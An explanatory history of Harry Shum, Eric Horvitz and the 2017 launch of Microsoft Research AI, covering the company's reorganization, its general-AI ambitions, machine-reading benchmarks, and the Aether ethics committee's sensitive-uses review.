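# Harry Shum and the 2017 launch of Microsoft Research AI

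## Microsoft's AI organization before the lab

In July 2017, on the day of a company event in London, Harry Shum announced a new Microsoft laboratory called Microsoft Research AI. Shum headed the company's AI and Research Group. Eric Horvitz, who had worked on artificial intelligence at Microsoft since the 1990s, led the lab, which was in Redmond, Washington. Shum and Horvitz wanted to reunite branches of AI research that had grown apart, such as computer vision and language processing, to get closer to a more general kind of AI.

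Ten months before the lab's launch, Microsoft had merged its research organization with several of its product teams. The merger brought researchers closer to products but did much less to connect researchers in different areas of AI. The lab's founders set out to bring those researchers together.

### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI system does one kind of task. Software that recognizes faces in photographs, for example, may do so better than most people, but it cannot answer a question about what the people in the picture are discussing. When Microsoft (2017) announced the lab, it said computers were getting better every day at individual tasks such as recognizing faces and spoken words.

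General AI, which nobody had built by 2017, means a single system that can handle a wide range of tasks. For example, an office assistant of this kind could recognize who has walked in, follow a spoken request about a contract, read the contract, and deal with a type of clause it had never encountered.

People used the phrase "general AI" loosely, and the lab's founders set no test for it. BigDATAwire (2017), a trade news site that covered the launch, described general AI as the old goal of programs or robots that imitate human intellect almost seamlessly. That is much harder to achieve than a "more general" AI, which could mean a system that does somewhat more things than the last one.

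### Harry Shum and Eric Horvitz

Shum came to AI through computer vision, the use of computers to interpret images. He earned a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996. Raj Reddy, one of his professors, recalled in Roth's profile of Shum for the university that Shum had worked on the hard problem of building three-dimensional models from images. Shum told CIO, a magazine for technology managers, that when he graduated it "wasn't the best time for AI graduates to find a good job", but that by 2016 anyone who could train a few layers of a neural network was getting job offers.

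Shum joined Microsoft Research the year he graduated. According to his Microsoft biography, *Harry Shum*, he went to Beijing in 1998 to help start the company's Chinese lab, later named Microsoft Research Asia, and rose from researcher to managing director over nine years there.

Shum then moved from research to product development, which he ran for Bing, Microsoft's search engine, from 2007 to 2013. The company spent billions in those years trying to catch up with Google. The Seattle Times judged that it never came close, but credited the engineering behind Bing with laying groundwork for Microsoft's cloud computing business and for Cortana, its voice-activated assistant. Shum called Bing a credible alternative, with about a third of American search traffic. By 2014 he was back in research and in charge of all of it at Microsoft. In his keynote at Microsoft Research's Faculty Summit that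 year, he highlighted two efforts: a tie-up between the company's academic search service, Bing and Cortana, and improvements in computer vision from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

Harry Shum, whom Microsoft chose to merge research with products, had spent long stretches in both. In a piece carried by IT World Canada, he explained that research is about what is new, while product development is about balancing features, quality and schedules.

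He told Roth that computers would understand spoken language as well as people within four to five years, and would see better than people within ten. He also defined AI as any program that learns from its own experience. This fairly describes the machine learning behind the products of the day, but it leaves out the decades in which most AI researchers wrote logical rules by hand.

Horvitz came to AI through neuroscience. As a biophysics graduate, he spent a summer recording the electrical activity of neurons in a mouse, but during his first year at Stanford's medical school he decided that this was a poor way to learn how thinking works. He told Quartz it was like pushing a wire into a computer's motherboard and trying to infer the operating system. He finished his medical degree and went on to a doctorate in AI.

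One of Horvitz's early programs was meant to help trauma surgeons tell quickly whether a patient was in respiratory distress or respiratory failure. Computers were slow at the time, and even a perfect answer would be useless if it came after the patient had died, so the program had to estimate whether it had time to reach a good decision. His 1990 thesis developed this into a general theory of how a system with limited computing power should choose among approximate methods. Quartz called the result a kind of self-awareness, which is a generous description of a machine that takes its own limits into account.

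Eric Horvitz joined Microsoft in 1993. One result of his research there was a Cortana feature that detects promises people make in their email and reminds them to keep them. Members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main society of AI researchers, elected him president in 2007. In 2009 he co-chaired a meeting on AI ethics at Asilomar in California. Aether, the ethics panel that Microsoft disclosed along with the lab, grew out of the same interest in AI ethics.

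Horvitz became director of Microsoft Research Labs, the post from which he would start Microsoft Research AI, at the beginning of May 2017, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Eric Horvitz, Former CCC Council Member, is New Head of Research* (2017). He succeeded Jeannette Wing, who was leaving for Columbia University, and took charge of the labs in Redmond, New York, Bangalore, and the two Cambridges, in Massachusetts and England. Peter Lee oversaw the remaining labs, in Asia, and Shum oversaw everything, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Quartz reported that Horvitz was to bring each lab's AI expertise into Microsoft's core products and set up a dedicated AI initiative in Redmond.

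### The reorganization of September 2016

The group that Shum ran was by then seven months old. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had created it on 29 September 2016 in an email to staff that GeekWire obtained and published. Qi Lu, who ran the division containing Office, Skype, Bing and Cortana, was leaving to recover from injuries after a bicycle accident, so Nadella split the division in two. Office and Skype went to Rajesh Jha, and the Bing and Cortana engineers went to Shum, who already ran Microsoft Research.

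Two more product units joined them: the Information Platform Group, led by David Ku, and the Ambient Computing and Robotics teams, led by Vijay Mital. Together they formed the Microsoft AI and Research Group, the company's fourth engineering division alongside Office, Windows and the cloud business.

Microsoft (2016) put the combined group at more than 5,000 people in a press release. The wording could mean 5,000 product engineers plus the researchers, but Shum's post on the company's blog that day, *The next milestone in Microsoft's AI journey*, confirms that the figure includes both. Microsoft Research had about 1,000 employees, according to The Seattle Times, so researchers made up roughly a fifth of the organization. Most of the other members shipped products.

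Nadella wanted them together because he thought computing was about to change in a way it had not in decades. In the memo, he attributed this change to better algorithms, enormous computing capacity, and the ability to work across very large sets of data. A research lab is good at producing algorithms, but the people who run a search engine have the computing capacity and the data. His slogan for the effort was "democratizing AI". According to the press release, this meant Microsoft would build assistants such as Cortana, put AI features into applications from Skype to Office, sell the same features to outside developers as services, and offer the underlying computing infrastructure.

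The slogan also reflected a commercial worry. Rob Sanfilippo, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, told GeekWire a year later that Microsoft was trying not to miss another giant opportunity, as it had with mobile phones and social media. More consumers knew Amazon's assistant, Alexa, than knew Cortana.

Shum argued for the merger in his blog post: "End-to-end innovation in AI will not come from isolated research labs alone." Such innovation would require combining advances in algorithms with what he called at-scale production workloads, or systems that serve large numbers of real users. Cortana, for example, had well over 100 million users.

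A week later he explained the merger to CIO. He claimed that almost every major product had benefited from Microsoft Research's work over 25 years, but said the work took too long to reach them. AI products needed to get the newest methods to users much faster, he argued, "so we see the need to accelerate the cycle from research to product."

Speech recognition was a good example of the delay. Microsoft's researchers had just set a record for the lowest error rate on Switchboard, a standard test of how well computers transcribe telephone conversations, and Shum hoped to match human transcribers soon. The interviewer asked why dictation played so small a part in Word and Office. Shum replied that there was really no reason for it, and promised that Microsoft was putting AI into all its products. The interviewer then asked when Windows would get the newer speech technology that Cortana used.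 Shum gave no date, but said researchers and product teams had joined forces to get research to users faster.

People inside the group soon had a success to point to. One researcher had devised a new method for recognizing human emotion, and within weeks Microsoft released it to cloud customers as an API, a service that outside programmers can call from their own software. Under the old arrangement, according to GeekWire, such a method might have sat unused for months or longer after the academic paper came out. This is one case, picked by people who had reason to think well of the merger, and the article gives no dates or comparison with earlier projects. Still, the faster release is the kind of result Shum had promised, although the system is a narrow one.

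Samir Diwan, a former Microsoft program manager who had left to run a startup, thought researchers might benefit more than product teams because they would get the data that products generate. He told GeekWire that most people expect product teams to benefit from research. He expected the real benefits to be years off.

Microsoft said the group had about 7,500 people in July 2017, and GeekWire reported nearly 8,000 that September, an increase of 60 percent in a year. Some of the growth came from internal transfers, including Joseph Sirosh's Azure Machine Learning team, which moved over from the cloud division. Some came from acquisitions. Microsoft bought Genee, which made scheduling software that understood ordinary language, and Maluuba, a deep learning startup. Maluuba's adviser Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, became an adviser to Shum. The rest of the growth came from hiring.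 GeekWire didn't break down the increase, so the 60 percent figure is a poor guide to how many AI specialists Microsoft added.

### How vision, speech and language became separate fields

Speech and vision researchers had been drifting apart for decades, at Microsoft as elsewhere, and seating researchers beside engineers does not by itself bring the two groups closer. In Microsoft's post about the merger, Shum recalled that speech, natural language and computer vision were among the first things Microsoft Research worked on, and he listed them as separate subjects.

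Artificial intelligence began as a single program of research. *Scientific Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 history by Horvitz and Mitchell, traces it to the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where the phrase "artificial intelligence" first appears. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their two co-authors wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. As the field matured, it split into subdisciplines, including language understanding, planning, vision, robotics and machine learning, with distinct but overlapping research communities. Researchers across these subdisciplines also differed in approach, with some building on logic, others using probability, and others preferring neural networks.

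In *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, Sloman (2006) gave mostly sociological reasons for the breakup of AI research. The number of researchers grew, and problems that had looked simple turned out to be deep. Researchers found it hard enough to keep up with their own areas, so they formed communities around their own problems, with their own methods, conferences and journals. Training made the division worse, because most newcomers came from other disciplines, had to catch up fast, and often read only what their supervisors read.

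Sloman added a less flattering cause. Early researchers had made extravagant predictions, and when these failed, their successors kept blaming the tools. Each disappointment started a new fashion in methods, which produced another faction that knew little about the others.

Specializing makes sense for individual researchers because specialists make progress, and a speech recognizer gets better when people work on speech. But the field's original goal suffers. Sloman was not sure that work done in separate subfields could ever be combined into a system resembling a human mind. Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, went further and argued that the problem comes from the nature of intelligence. If intelligent behavior comes from many parts working together, none of them intelligent alone, then a field made up only of specialists in the parts has no place for anyone to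 study how they interact. Brachman was also arguing for the continued importance of the AAAI, which loses much of its purpose if AI is no longer one field, and he hedged on how far the fragmentation had gone, but his point about interaction does not depend on either.

Deep learning gave speech and vision researchers a common method, which they had mostly lacked before, but they went on applying it separately. Horvitz and Mitchell date the first surprising result to 2009, when deep neural networks cut the error rate on Switchboard after more than a decade of almost no progress. Soon afterward, a network called AlexNet did surprisingly well at recognizing objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. Most of the work dealt with language alone or images alone, with early exceptions such as programs that write captions for pictures. In July 2017, BigDATAwire still described the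 subfields as largely evolving apart.

Microsoft's own research was similarly split into separate specialties. Horvitz described it to GeekWire as "wedges of competency," such as a great speech recognition system and a great vision and captioning system.

He had tried joining such pieces himself, on a small scale. In 2009 he worked on an automated host for a two-person trivia game, which combined vision, speech and social judgment in one program. The system calculated how long it would need to compose and speak a sentence, and predicted whether speaking at that moment would be socially acceptable. If its camera picked up a third person in the background, it paused the game and asked whether that person would like to join. *Integrative AI*, Bohus, Horvitz and Zitnick's outline of a Microsoft Research session on systems of this type, described the engineering of larger ones, robust enough to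 act in the open world, as "still very much in its infancy".

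## The July 2017 launch and what Shum meant by general AI

Shum announced Microsoft Research AI in London on 12 July 2017, at an event for scientists, technology experts and journalists that also marked 20 years of Microsoft's research lab in Cambridge, England. Microsoft's own account of the event began with AI for Earth, a program of more than $2 million to give environmental groups AI tools and training. The company also announced a free iPhone app for blind people, a design guide for AI products, and live subtitles for PowerPoint. Its account described the new lab in part of one sentence, as a "research and incubation hub" for the most difficult challenges in AI.

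### Staff, groups and partners

Most of the lab's scientists already worked for Microsoft. Horvitz told Business Insider that the lab was a "key strategic effort" to bring together roughly 100 of the company's AI experts so that they could do more, faster. Weinberger's *Microsoft is forming a grand army of experts* put that at about a tenth of Microsoft Research's staff. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Creates New AI Lab to Take on Google's DeepMind* (2017) gave the number as more than 100, while Xconomy's *Microsoft Paints Picture of Helpful A.I., Deployed to Benefit Humans* counted 87 people on the lab's staff page. The higher figures may include people Microsoft had yet to hire.

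These people worked in 15 groups, according to BigDATAwire, including deep learning, conversational systems, machine teaching and natural language processing. The lab's website listed 13 projects, among them aerial informatics, immersive rooms and biomedical text processing. The groups BigDATAwire named are the kind of specialties Shum and Horvitz wanted to reunite, so the lab began by putting the specialists in one organization without changing their teams.

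Horvitz also planned to hire people from fields outside computer science, such as cognitive psychology, and to work with the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These plans had no obvious use in Bing or Office, but they fit his interest in how minds work, which he had had since he was an undergraduate.

### Shum's blog post

Shum explained the lab in a post on Microsoft's blog the same day. He wrote that it would tackle some of the hardest problems in AI and get the results into products faster. The 2016 reorganization already had that purpose, but Shum added the aim of reuniting machine learning, perception and natural language processing.

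Shum wanted tools that combined the skills computers already had and added "some of the abilities that come naturally to people". He named two of these abilities. One was using knowledge from one task in another, as a person who can drive a car soon learns to drive a van. The other was a commonsense understanding of the world, which Horvitz later illustrated with gravity, social relationships, and the way a glass holds water.

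Shum also wrote that the integrated approach could produce systems that understand language and act on it. Such a system would move a meeting to Friday when asked, whereas a speech recognizer can only transcribe the request. Of his hopes, this was the closest to being realized, since Cortana already reminded users about promises they had made in email.

### Machine reading

Shum's main example was machine reading, which he thought could help a doctor find an important fact among thousands of documents. A machine reading system has to return the answer itself, whereas an ordinary search engine returns documents that probably contain it.

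In a post two months before the launch, Microsoft illustrated the difficulty with the question "What is John Smith's citizenship?" The text might say only that "he" has a U.S. passport. To answer, a system has to work out that "he" is John Smith and know that people usually hold passports from countries where they are citizens. Ming Zhou, who led language research at the company's Beijing lab, called this a cognitive task, unlike recognizing an image, which he called perception.

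Shum wrote that doing it well requires combining disciplines such as natural language processing and deep learning, and that Microsoft's "integrated approach" was leading a competition in the field. Shum did not name the competition, but two weeks later Xiaodong He (2017) repeated the claim in *Transfer learning for machine reading comprehension*, with a link to the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). SQuAD contains more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. It is easier than the passport example in one respect, because the answer is always a run of words that the system can copy from the paragraph.

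In early May the leading system was R-NET, built by the Natural Language Computing Group at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. One example in the group's paper, *R-NET* (2017), is a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla, who asked the financier J. P. Morgan for more money. When Morgan asked where the first sum had gone, Tesla replied that he had suffered from the Panic of 1901, which Morgan had caused. The system is asked what Tesla blamed for the loss.

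R-NET first turns each word of the question and the paragraph into a list of numbers, and adjusts them according to the words on either side. It then compares every word in the paragraph with the question, and gives less weight to words that have little to do with it. Next it compares the paragraph with itself, because networks of this type retain information about distant words poorly, and a clue to the answer may be several sentences away. Finally it picks the positions where the answer most probably starts and ends, which here gives "Panic of 1901".

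Eighteen separately trained copies of R-NET, combined by adding their confidence scores, matched the expected answer exactly on 76.9 percent of the test questions, while people did so on 82.3 percent.

This was a strong result, but poor evidence for Shum's argument about reuniting fields. Deep learning is a method rather than a separate subject, and by 2017 it was normal to apply it to natural language processing, as Microsoft's university rivals on SQuAD were also doing. R-NET's developers also tried to add knowledge of grammar, a traditional concern of language researchers. They fed the network part-of-speech labels, built in a component that followed each sentence's grammatical structure, and trained the system to analyze grammar as an extra task. None of this improved its answers, though they cautioned that the finding applied only to their own setup. The Redmond team had a better claim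 to integrating fields, since Microsoft reported that the team was building the company's older language research into its algorithms.

R-NET also came from a lab in Beijing, while the new lab was in Redmond. Redmond's entry, ReasoNet, was close behind R-NET with 75.0 percent. It came from the Deep Learning Group there, according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft is doubling down on machine reading*.

Later in July, the Stanford researchers Jia and Liang (2017) showed in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* that one sentence added to the end of a paragraph could mislead systems with high SQuAD scores. They wrote each sentence by changing key words in the question, inventing an answer to the changed question, and combining the two into a statement, which crowd workers then corrected. One paragraph said that the quarterback John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38.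 The added sentence gave the jersey number of a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading system changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

Adding whichever sentence did the most damage lowered the average score of 16 systems from 75 to 36 percent, on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. R-NET was not among them, but ReasoNet was, and its score fell from 81.1 to 39.4. With an added sentence picked at random, ReasoNet's score fell to 49.8, while people's fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. Jia and Liang concluded that the systems could not distinguish a sentence that answers a question from one that merely shares words with it. That is a serious fault in a tool for Shum's doctor, whose thousands of documents would contain many sentences about similar patients and drugs.

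Microsoft's researchers had been more careful than Shum. Furu Wei of the Beijing lab had said in May that even a system that matched people on SQuAD would not truly read and comprehend as a person does. The lab's system passed the human score the following January with 82.650 percent, as eWeek reported in *Microsoft's AI Sets New Machine Reading Comprehension Record* (2018).

The new lab's most relevant work on reading was a system called SynNet, which bears on Shum's hope of using knowledge from one task in another. Reading systems needed thousands of questions and answers written by people, and nobody had written any for a new disease or a new product manual. SynNet learned from questions about Wikipedia articles which parts of an article people tend to ask about and how to phrase a question about each part. Its developers could then give it articles on a new subject and use the questions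 it wrote to train a reading system. He reported that a system trained this way did almost as well on news articles as one trained on questions that people had written about the news. The knowledge carried over from one subject to another within the same task, which is much less than a person carries over when moving from reading to arithmetic.

### "More general" and "general"

In his post, Shum wrote of a broader goal, "creating technology with more sophisticated and nuanced capabilities", which describes nearly any improvement. He never used the phrase "general AI". Microsoft went further on the lab's website, which BigDATAwire quoted, saying the lab would probe the foundations of intelligence and use what it learned to develop "a more general, flexible artificial intelligence". Similar wording had already appeared in a Microsoft Research blog post in June, which
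described moving "from narrow AI to more general AI".

Horvitz gave Bloomberg the most ambitious version, in which general AI meant a single system. Bloomberg's example was a system that could plan the best route through a city, find ways to cut your income tax bill, and understand sarcasm and gestures.

A programmer could put a route planner and a tax calculator into one application, but that would not make it general. A general system could also do a third job that nobody had built it to do, so the abilities in Shum's post matter more than the number of skills in one program.

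Horvitz was more modest when he wrote for other researchers. In *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences* (2017), he described the aim as "a deeper understanding of methods that could support more general artificial intelligence". A lab could gain that understanding without building a general system. According to M+E Connections' *Microsoft Research Director*, he named three aspirations in the accompanying talk: more general intelligence, collaboration between people and AI, and insight into AI's effects on society.

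He also told Business Insider about nearer-term uses, such as a version of Excel that catches errors in formulas before the user makes them. Weinberger described general AI as a major long-term goal of the lab and defined it as a machine that would think and reason like a human. That definition was much stronger than anything Shum had written.

Shum came closest to defining general AI in September, at the opening of a U.S.-Chinese technology institute. According to GeekWire, he said that computers were already very good at particular jobs, but that AI was no match for a human child at general tasks. He had made a similar comparison in July, when he wrote of a child's ability to understand the world through touch, sight and smell. He seems to have used "general tasks" to mean the ordinary things a child can do without special training. He also warned the September audience against thinking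 that most AI problems had been solved, and said the field was still very early.

These statements suggest that by "general AI" Shum meant work toward systems that could do more kinds of things with less preparation for each. He did not promise a machine with the full range of human abilities.

### The press and the rival labs

Journalists mostly covered the launch as part of a race between AI labs. Bloomberg's headline named DeepMind, the London lab that Google had bought in 2014, and its article listed Google Brain, OpenAI and the small Czech company GoodAI as other competitors. In Fortune, *Microsoft Debuts AI Unit to Take on Tricky Questions* (Darrow, 2017) called the lab "roughly analogous" to DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft launches new lab to explore multi-purpose AI, adds ethics panel* (2017) described it as the latest of several new labs, after DeepMind's in Canada and one that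 the Chinese search company Baidu had opened in Silicon Valley.

Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, gave the boldest description in his weekly AI newsletter, *Import AI* (2017). He wrote that Microsoft was turning part of its research organization into a "dedicated AGI-development shop" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) that would compete with OpenAI and DeepMind. Clark thought that Microsoft's researchers published many interesting papers but were spread thin, without much momentum in any one direction.

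Clark had a point about the lack of direction, and Horvitz's complaint about separate specialties was similar. But "AGI-development shop" overstates what Microsoft had announced. DeepMind was founded in 2010 to pursue general intelligence, and by 2017 it had beaten champions at Go. Microsoft had regrouped about 100 of its own researchers, who kept their existing specialties and were also supposed to help improve the company's products. Shum named no rival in his post, and wrote that the advances would not come from one company alone. Horvitz was a founding co-chair of the Partnership on AI, in which Microsoft worked with several of these rivals on AI ethics.

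A closer comparison was MultiModel, a design Google researchers had published a month before the launch. BigDATAwire saw it as a similar attempt to unite subfields of AI. Google's researchers tried to do this inside one model, while Microsoft started by bringing together the people who worked in those subfields.

### Would bringing specialists together work?

Horvitz said "centrifugal force" had pulled the field apart, so that experts in computer vision rarely talked to experts in language. He wanted to get them talking again and working on common goals. In a September interview with GeekWire, he described Microsoft's "wedges of competency" and said he also wanted to understand "the mysteries of the human intellect".

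A good argument for the plan is that some problems, such as deciding when a talking machine should interrupt someone, span several specialties, and specialists who never meet are unlikely to solve them. Horvitz's trivia host, for example, had needed vision, speech and social judgment at once. Researchers who work together may also notice that a method from one field solves a problem in another, as had happened with deep learning.

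But joining three skills only made the trivia host better at hosting a trivia game, and gave it no way to learn another job. Shum's post is consistent with this, because he treated common sense and the transfer of knowledge as things to add after combining the existing skills. He did not explain how the specialists would produce them. Combining skills may be how common sense begins, since a child learns about water by seeing it, touching it and hearing people talk about it. But neither Shum nor Horvitz made that argument at the launch, and none of the lab's early results tested it.

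On a Microsoft Research (2017) podcast in December, Horvitz conceded that AI had not reached the level of a toddler in common sense. He also asked how people move from one thing to another with all their skills, and how those skills are coordinated. He presented this as something nobody understood, though the lab's plan depended on an answer.

On the same podcast he compared the work to that of the Wright brothers, whose biography he had given to his staff. He said heavier-than-air flight had seemed almost unreachable, yet only 50 summers separated canvas flapping on a beach from the Boeing 707. He wondered whether the next 50 might bring an understanding of how minds work. The comparison is a fair argument for patience, but the Wright brothers could see whether their machine had left the ground, and the lab had no similarly clear test of success.

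Neither Shum nor Horvitz said what result would show the lab had succeeded, or when to expect it. Shum's only evidence of progress was the SQuAD ranking, which measured one narrow skill. He wrote that full reading comprehension was necessary to "measure and achieve general intelligence AI", but gave no score that would count. A better test would have been to give one system several unfamiliar tasks and see how much help it needed with each.

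### Speed and responsibility

Shum attributed AI's rapid progress to better algorithms, cloud computing and plentiful training data. "We can't – and don't want to – put the brakes on this speed of progress," he wrote, adding that Microsoft did want to advance responsibly.

The sentence contains two claims. Microsoft alone probably could not have slowed the field, since its competitors had the same algorithms and plenty of data. But it could have slowed its own work, and Shum was stating a preference not to. He justified this by the good that AI could do, from sorting email to finding personalized cancer treatments, and did not discuss any circumstances in which Microsoft would wait. Horvitz took a similar view on the podcast, saying that "no one will stop the march of our curiosity" and that the question was how much to invest in doing the work carefully.

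Shum asked for two things from responsible AI. The first was that users should be able to understand how AI tools work and what data they rely on. Many machine learning systems were black boxes, meaning that even their creators often could not tell how they reached a conclusion. Xconomy noted that one of the lab's projects, "Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models", addressed this. Deep learning made the problem harder. R-NET could pick out the words "Panic of 1901", but the calculation that selected them was spread over thousands of numbers.

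He also wanted AI to be "as inclusive and unbiased as possible". He gave no example in the post, but offered one in December at a conference in China. Shum, who had run an English-language search engine for six years, told CGTN in *The bias of Artificial Intelligence* that searching for pictures of a "CEO" in any such engine returns no women and no Asians.

At the Faculty Summit, Horvitz gave a more personal example of why care was necessary. He had tried out his Tesla's Autopilot with his family in the car, and he said it looked very reliable until the car turned into oncoming traffic without any signal. Earlier that year he had helped organize a meeting at which about 50 computer scientists and other experts wrote down their worst fears about AI. They had to set out each step that would lead to disaster, and then one team defended the scenario while another argued against it.

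Inside Microsoft, the job of spotting such problems early went to the new ethics panel, Aether.

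## The Aether ethics committee

Aether is short for AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research. Bloomberg reported that, under the plan Microsoft announced with the lab, each corporate division would send a representative, Horvitz would chair the meetings, and the panel would report directly to Nadella. Shum did not mention the committee in his blog post about the lab.

A week later Horvitz wrote that the panel would advise Nadella and the senior leadership on best practices. *Microsoft Showcases Its AI Leadership*, by a CCS Insight analyst who attended the London event, reported that the panel would also produce a design guide for product teams. The guide would follow ten principles for AI development that Nadella had announced in June 2016. Horvitz told GeekWire that by September the panel was meeting about every two weeks.

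Horvitz therefore ran both the lab and the panel. He knew what researchers were about to make possible and could warn the product divisions early, and engineers were more likely to listen to him than to an ethicist from outside. But if the panel ever wanted to hold back the lab's work, its chair would also be responsible for the lab's success.

The reporting lines reduced this problem a little. Horvitz, as head of the lab, answered to Shum, whose group was under pressure to release AI products quickly. The panel answered to Nadella, so it could raise a concern without going through Shum. The cases Microsoft later made public also concerned products and customers rather than the lab's research, so the conflict may have mattered less than it seems.

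### When Aether began

Accounts differ on when Aether was founded. Bloomberg reported in July 2017 that Microsoft was creating the panel. But *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website, dates the committee to 2016 and names Horvitz and Brad Smith, now Microsoft's president, as co-founders. The page also calls 2017 the committee's first year.

In *Satya Nadella email to employees*, Nadella (2018) gave a third version that March, crediting Shum and Smith with establishing the committee. The trade magazine Redmond Channel Partner (2018) interpreted the email as announcing a new committee that Shum and Smith would lead.

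These accounts would agree if Horvitz and Smith started the group in 2016, Microsoft made it public in 2017, and Shum and Smith had become its executive sponsors by 2018. That is a guess, but it is consistent with Horvitz's statement in July 2017 that Microsoft had "recently announced the formation" of Aether, which dates only the announcement. Nadella's email also described a more powerful group than the first reports had, made up of senior leaders who would write internal policy and decide how to respond to specific problems.

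Microsoft had good reason to start such a group in 2016. That year it released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that users manipulated into posting offensive remarks. The company apologized publicly, and the World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021) traces Microsoft's later ethical principles to the episode. Microsoft also helped found the Partnership on AI, whose other members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, DeepMind and IBM. Horvitz was due to become the Partnership's sole chair in 2018.

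Microsoft adopted six principles of its own in 2018, including fairness, transparency and accountability. That year it also published *The Future Computed*, a book with a foreword by Smith and Shum and a chapter on principles and laws for AI. Aether took on the job of deciding whether Microsoft should sell a particular system to a particular customer, which neither a list of principles nor an industry forum could settle.

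### The sensitive-uses review

In 2017 one of Aether's working groups proposed a test for deciding which AI projects needed special review before release. According to Horvitz's website, a project is sensitive if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any of the following:

- causing a person significant physical or psychological injury;
- seriously harming a person's legal position or life opportunities, such as immigration status or access to credit, work, housing or health care;
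- restricting human rights, such as privacy, free expression, freedom of movement or peaceful assembly.

The word "misuse" makes the test broader. A team cannot avoid review by explaining that it built the product for something harmless.

The process starts when somebody notices that a project may meet the test. Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* says the test is meant for internal teams and for employees who deal with customers. Relying on employees to notice is a weak point, because a salesperson close to signing a contract has a reason not to.

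The case then went to a Sensitive Uses committee, whose members had expertise in several areas. They studied the project in detail, reviewed their decisions in similar cases, and wrote guidance for the product team. They presented new or difficult cases to the full Aether committee. If questions remained, Aether took them to Microsoft's senior leadership, often with several options and the tradeoffs of each.

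Aether's power therefore depended on executives who could overrule it. But Horvitz insisted at a Carnegie Mellon University conference in April 2018 that "this committee has teeth," according to Cosmic Log's *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics* (2018). He said that Microsoft had cut off significant sales. In other cases it had made the sale but set written limits, including a ban on some uses of "data-driven pattern recognition", according to Computing's *Microsoft severs links with some customers over fears of AI abuse*.

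Horvitz named no customers or products, and Computing's headline probably overstated what happened. CIO Dive, which updated its article to clarify his remarks, said the lost sales were to potential customers. Turning down new business is still costly, but easier than withdrawing a product a customer already depends on.

### A police request for face recognition

The best-documented refusal became public in April 2019. A California law enforcement agency had asked Microsoft to put face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Smith said the officers wanted to scan the face of anyone they pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*.

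Developers had trained the system mostly on pictures of white people and men, so it was less reliable for everyone else. If it wrongly matched a driver to a suspect, the police might hold that driver for questioning. Microsoft concluded that this would happen disproportionately to women and minorities. "We said this technology is not your answer," Smith recalled.

The request met the second and third parts of Aether's test, because a false match could affect a driver's legal position and freedom of movement, and errors would affect some people more than others. Smith's account did not mention Aether, but Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* covered a later report in which Microsoft linked the refusal to the sensitive-uses review and called the proposed use "premature".

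The word "premature" leaves open the possibility that Microsoft would agree once the software was more accurate. Greater accuracy would address the objection about unequal errors, but not the one that police should not scan the face of every driver they stop. Claims Journal (2019) noted that Microsoft had not ruled out selling face recognition to police in general. Smith wanted governments to regulate the technology and warned that without rules, companies might be drawn into a "race to the bottom".

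Aether also contributed to decisions about the use of face recognition in a federal prison and to Microsoft's internal policy on Defense Department contracts. Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, described both in a 2020 case study, which VentureBeat summarized in *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice*. Newman counted seven working groups inside Aether and thought the committee showed the need for ethical leadership from the top. Her study was done outside Microsoft but relied partly on interviews with Horvitz.

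### Shum on ethics review

Shum wanted Microsoft to consider ethics before every release, as well as in the cases that employees flagged. On 25 March 2019, he said at EmTech Digital, a San Francisco conference, that Microsoft would "one day very soon" add an AI ethics review to its standard pre-release product checks. Cosmic Log's *Microsoft to add AI ethics to product checklist* (2019) reported that the review would join the existing audits of privacy, security and accessibility.

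The promise also shows that, nearly two years after Microsoft announced Aether, a product could still go on sale without a routine ethics check if nobody had identified it as sensitive.

Shum told the audience that the industry had already failed to anticipate flaws in its technology and some of the harmful ways people used it. He expected the problem to get harder as AI became better at reading emotions, holding conversations, and producing stories and pictures that people could not distinguish from human work. Such systems would make it easier to fake audio, images and video, according to MIT Technology Review's *Tech companies must anticipate the looming risks as AI gets creative*.

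Shum's main example of a remedy was the altered photographs Microsoft had added to its data to improve its face recognition, with a wider range of skin colors, eyebrows and lighting. This addresses the kind of error that worried Smith in California. But Shum acknowledged that technology alone could not solve these problems and that self-regulation would not be enough.

In 2017 he had written that Microsoft did not want to put the brakes on AI. A mandatory review before release would be a modest brake if reviewers could delay a product, but he did not say whether they could.

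### The Office of Responsible AI

Later in 2019, Aether helped Microsoft form the Office of Responsible AI, a permanent office for much of this work. Natasha Crampton, who had been Aether's chief counsel, came to lead it. The office took over the sensitive-uses review. It also sets company-wide rules, prepares employees and customers to follow them, and handles public policy.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote its main rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, with Aether's experts. The standard turns each of Microsoft's six AI principles into requirements for product teams. Microsoft produced the first version in 2019 and published the second in 2022.

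The new office partly resolved the conflict between Horvitz's two roles. Crampton reports to Smith, so the people who run the reviews no longer work under the head of a research lab. They are still Microsoft employees, and the company's leaders make the final decisions.

ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* expressed doubts about the early results. It described how Aether and the office were supposed to sort cases and pass recommendations upward, but said most of Microsoft's AI policies were "still in a pilot phase".

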